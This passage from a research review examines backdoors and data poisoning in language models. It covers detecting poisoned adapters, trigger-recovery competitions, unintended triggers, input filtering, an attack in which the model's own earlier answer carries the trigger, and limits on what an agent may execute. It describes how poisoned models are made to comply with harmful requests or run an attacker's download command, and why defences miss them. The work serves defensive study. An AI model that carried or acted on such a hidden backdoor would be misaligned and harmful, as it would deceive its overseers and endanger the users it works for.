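The second list worked because it still contained five other RFC citations, and these adapters responded to almost any RFC citation. Without those five citations, recall fell to 83% for the gap and 87% for the mean. The missed adapters all had 15 to 19 poisoned examples, and their backdoors often failed even on the exact trigger.

A tester can't know in advance which phrases will overlap with the trigger. In Llama 3.2 1B, the same training phrase produced a backdoor anchored on "per", and nine of the 25 phrases in a longer list without RFC citations happened to begin with those letters. This lucky overlap made the list strong against Llama, even though it was weak against Qwen.

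The trigger made of common words was much harder to detect. With no related phrase in the list, the gap was 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031 for the three poisoned adapters and 0.029 for a clean one, so the gap did not distinguish them. The mean worked somewhat better, at 0.004 for the clean adapter and 0.014, 0.008 and 0.019 for the poisoned ones. Two of the poisoned adapters were clearly above Lelle's earlier threshold of 0.008, and one was right at it.

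That clean adapter also shows how fragile the thresholds are, because its gap would have exceeded the earlier limits of 0.025 and 0.028, making it a false positive. The first experiment had no false positives because Lelle chose the thresholds to pass the four clean adapters.

Lelle also tried to detect backdoors from the weights alone. One statistic, the variation in the size of the weight updates across the adapter's components, perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters among the 34 trained on Qwen 1.5B. It did only a little better than chance on Qwen 7B, where differences between random seeds were larger than the effect of the poison. The threshold also failed on adapters of other sizes. It missed every poisoned adapter with half as many trainable weights and flagged every clean one with twice as many.

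### Competitions to find planted triggers

Two competitions from 2023 and 2024 tested whether people could work backwards from a bad behaviour to its trigger. They used older models, but the results are still informative because the organisers knew the actual triggers.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia models to produce 100 harmful target strings, each in response to ten different triggers. Participants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

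One score measured how closely the model's output for a submitted string matched the target. The other, recall, measured how closely the submitted strings resembled the triggers the organisers had planted. The winning entry scored 0.987 on the first and 0.167 on recall. Recall gives partial credit for shared words, so 0.167 does not mean that the entry found 16.7% of the triggers. Randomly sampled sentences similar to the known triggers scored between 0.14 and 0.17. The winners could make the model produce almost any target, but they had recovered almost nothing about the planted triggers.

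*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) revisits this challenge and reports a best recall only 0.027 above that of random sampling. It suggests that the difference between forcing a target and recovering its trigger grows with model size, but leaves testing this on larger models to future work.

In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe a contest with a better outcome. They trained five Llama 2 7B models to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned 25% of the preference data so that each model would comply when the prompt contained its own trigger. Participants did not receive any triggers and had to find strings of 5 to 15 tokens that made the replies as harmful as possible, according to a reward model that gives lower scores to more harmful text.

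There were 12 valid entries. One participant, Krystof Mitka, found one of the five triggers exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. The two best entries compared the five models with each other. All five came from the same base model, so a token whose embedding had moved unusually far in one model was probably part of that model's trigger. For four of the models, the winning team's version of this method cut the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. With 62 candidates there are about 900 million sequences of five tokens, compared with 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several such models to compare.

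Results from the 2026 scanner suggest that triggers are sometimes much easier to recover. Without comparing models, the scanner ranked the exact trigger first in 25 of the 41 fixed-sentence models. But each of those models had learned a single trigger that appeared in half of its training examples, whereas each Pythia model in the 2023 challenge had learned 1,000 triggers.

### Strings that work without being planted

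Entrants in both competitions found unintended triggers, which are strings that produce the target behaviour although nobody planted them. In the 2024 contest, the winning team's string for the fourth model shared no token with the planted trigger and had a stronger effect, with an average reward of −7.09 compared with −5.18 for the planted trigger. Rando and colleagues write that this was the only entry to outperform a planted trigger, but their leaderboard shows another for the same model, at −6.02.

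In the 2023 challenge, searches that started from a planted trigger could easily find a better string nearby. Maloyan and colleagues report that the organisers tried to prevent this in the models for the final phase but only partly succeeded.

A search can easily find such strings even when they are almost impossible to find by chance. In the logistic model from earlier sections, the log-odds of the target behaviour start at −6 and the trigger adds 8.50. Suppose that every other token in a vocabulary of 100,000 also adds a small random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The total added by five random tokens then has a standard deviation of about 1.1, and the probability that it reaches 8.50 is about one in 70 trillion. But the best single token in the vocabulary adds about 2.2, so a search that puts it in all five positions adds about 11, more than the planted trigger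 does.

The numbers are invented, and real tokens interact. But the example illustrates how a model can respond normally to nearly every unusual string and still be vulnerable to anyone who can search for the exceptions.

It is less clear how many unintended triggers the backdoor causes. Some are probably altered versions of the planted string. Others might work equally well on an unpoisoned model, since searches can also find garbled prompts that have a chosen effect on such models. The winning team found its string for the fourth model by making the model's standard refusal less probable, a method adapted from attacks on ordinary chatbots. Running the same search on a model trained without poison and comparing how long the two searches take would show how much the backdoor contributes.

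For their baselines, Rando and colleagues added five random strings to the prompts and averaged the rewards. The results hint that strings not found by a search can also have some effect.

| Model | No added string | Random strings | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.78 | −0.50 | −12.09 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 2.38 | −6.12 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.59 | −5.62 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 0.80 | −5.11 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 0.93 | −7.44 |

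Random strings lowered the reward in every model, by 2% to 30% as much as the trigger did. The models may have partly learned to respond to any odd string at the end of a request, or odd strings may make replies worse even in unpoisoned models. The baselines include no unpoisoned model to compare with.

Any string that reveals the planted behaviour is useful to a defender, even if it is not the real trigger. But training the model to ignore that string may leave the real trigger intact, and adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* made the backdoors harder to detect.

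### Filtering the input

A developer who can't find the trigger can try to keep it from reaching the model. ONION, a filter from 2021, removes words that make a text much less probable. It uses a separate language model to calculate the perplexity of the whole text, P₀, and its perplexity without word i, Pᵢ, and removes the word if P₀ − Pᵢ is large. For example, if a meaningless string raised a sentence's perplexity from 60 to 300, P₀ − Pᵢ would be 240.

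Control tests by Hu and colleagues indicate how well a perfect filter could work against a rare trigger string. When they replaced the trigger with a neutral identifier or left it out, poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples. With the trigger, the 4B agent produced it in 1.8% of samples.

Filtering fails on their other trigger, a file path that contains a company's name, because such a path is normal text and an agent that works with files needs to read it. Filters for rare strings can also flag harmless text, since serial numbers, foreign names and passwords look improbable too. Re-encoding glitch tokens, the repair described earlier, would not help against either trigger because it leaves the text unchanged.

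### Triggers in the model's own answers

A filter on the user's messages can't remove a trigger that appears only in the model's answers. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, trained models to treat an ordinary word in their own previous answer as a trigger. A harmless first question leads the model to use the word. The user then makes a harmful request, and the model complies because the word is now part of the conversation.

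Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek-R1 on 1,000 conversations each. With 5% of the conversations poisoned, the attack success rate was 93.8% for Llama 2, 100% for Mistral and Gemma, and 83.8% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates count only conversations in which the trigger word had appeared. It appeared in 60% of the test conversations for Llama 2 and 22% for Gemma, so the full attack would have worked about 56% of the time on Llama 2 and 22% on Gemma. Zhang and colleagues report that better first questions make the word appear almost every time, and they treat the original, higher rates as the success rates of the full attack.

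The models also learned to respond to slightly more than the trigger word itself. When the first question failed to produce the word, Gemma still complied with 17% of harmful requests, compared with 1% after an unrelated first question. It did so even though the training data paired each poisoned conversation with a similar one in which the word was missing and the model refused. The topic of the conversation or a related word may have been enough to trigger compliance.

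Zhang and colleagues tried four defences: ONION; back-translation, which rewords text by translating it into another language and back; RAP, which checks how a small addition changes the output; and storing the weights at lower precision. None worked reliably. At a poisoning rate of 5%, back-translation lowered the attack success rate from 93.8% to 75.8% in Llama 2 and from 83.8% to 71.0% in DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and colleagues call the defences' effect minimal, which seems too strong for these cases, although the DeepSeek-R1 figure may come from a small sample, since 22 successes in 31 conversations would also give 71.0%.

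The attack is limited to conversations with at least two turns, and starting a new conversation removes the trigger. The researchers have not tested whether the attack still works when other messages come between the trigger and the harmful request. Testers could also find the trigger by running many natural conversations, because it is an ordinary word that appears in roughly 0.02% to 0.19% of exchanges in three public collections of conversations. At a rate of 0.06%, about six of 10,000 test conversations would contain it, though testers would have to follow each of those exchanges with a harmful request to see the effect.

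### Controlling where the training data come from

Keeping poison out of the training data would prevent the backdoor. Hu and colleagues suggest favouring trusted sources, giving anonymous web text less weight, and screening documents for poison. The best evidence for screening is Graf and colleagues' estimate that only about 0.13% of the pages an attacker might try would end up in a filtered dataset.

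Filtering is difficult because it has to catch nearly every poisoned document. Hu and colleagues' main experiments used about 500,000 of them. A filter that removed 99% would leave 5,000, and a 4B agent trained with 2,500 still produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. Many of the poisoned documents also looked like routine technical writing, with no rare string or chat format to search for.

A record of where data came from is useful only to someone who can check it. A user who downloads a fine-tuned model normally can't see its training data, and in the attack Lelle studied, the person who publishes the adapter also writes the poisoned training examples.

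### Limiting what an agent may execute

If the target behaviour is an action, a developer can block it without knowing the trigger. Hu and colleagues consider this the more practical defence for agents. They recommend, but did not test, running commands in an isolated environment with few permissions, allowing only approved commands, asking a person to confirm risky ones, and using a classifier to check commands before they run.

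This backdoor would be fairly easy to defend against because it always produces the same kind of command, which downloads a script from a fixed address and runs it. An agent without access to that address could not complete the attack, however often the trigger appeared. Blocking access would also work when the trigger is an ordinary string, which filters can't remove.

Human confirmation offers limited protection here. The file-path trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a normal step, so a user might approve the attacker's command along with the legitimate ones. A classifier could make a similar mistake, and because the attacker's command is fixed, a classifier that labels it harmless once will probably do so every time.

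Restricting an agent's actions also does little against a backdoor whose output looks like ordinary work. A coding agent could write a program with a subtle security flaw using only permitted commands, and the harm would come later, when someone runs the program elsewhere. Hu and colleagues call this case particularly concerning. It is still unknown whether such a backdoor could survive an agent's full training. Catching it would require reviewing the code itself. The insecure-code test in Microsoft's scanner does this by automatically searching for known types of flaw.
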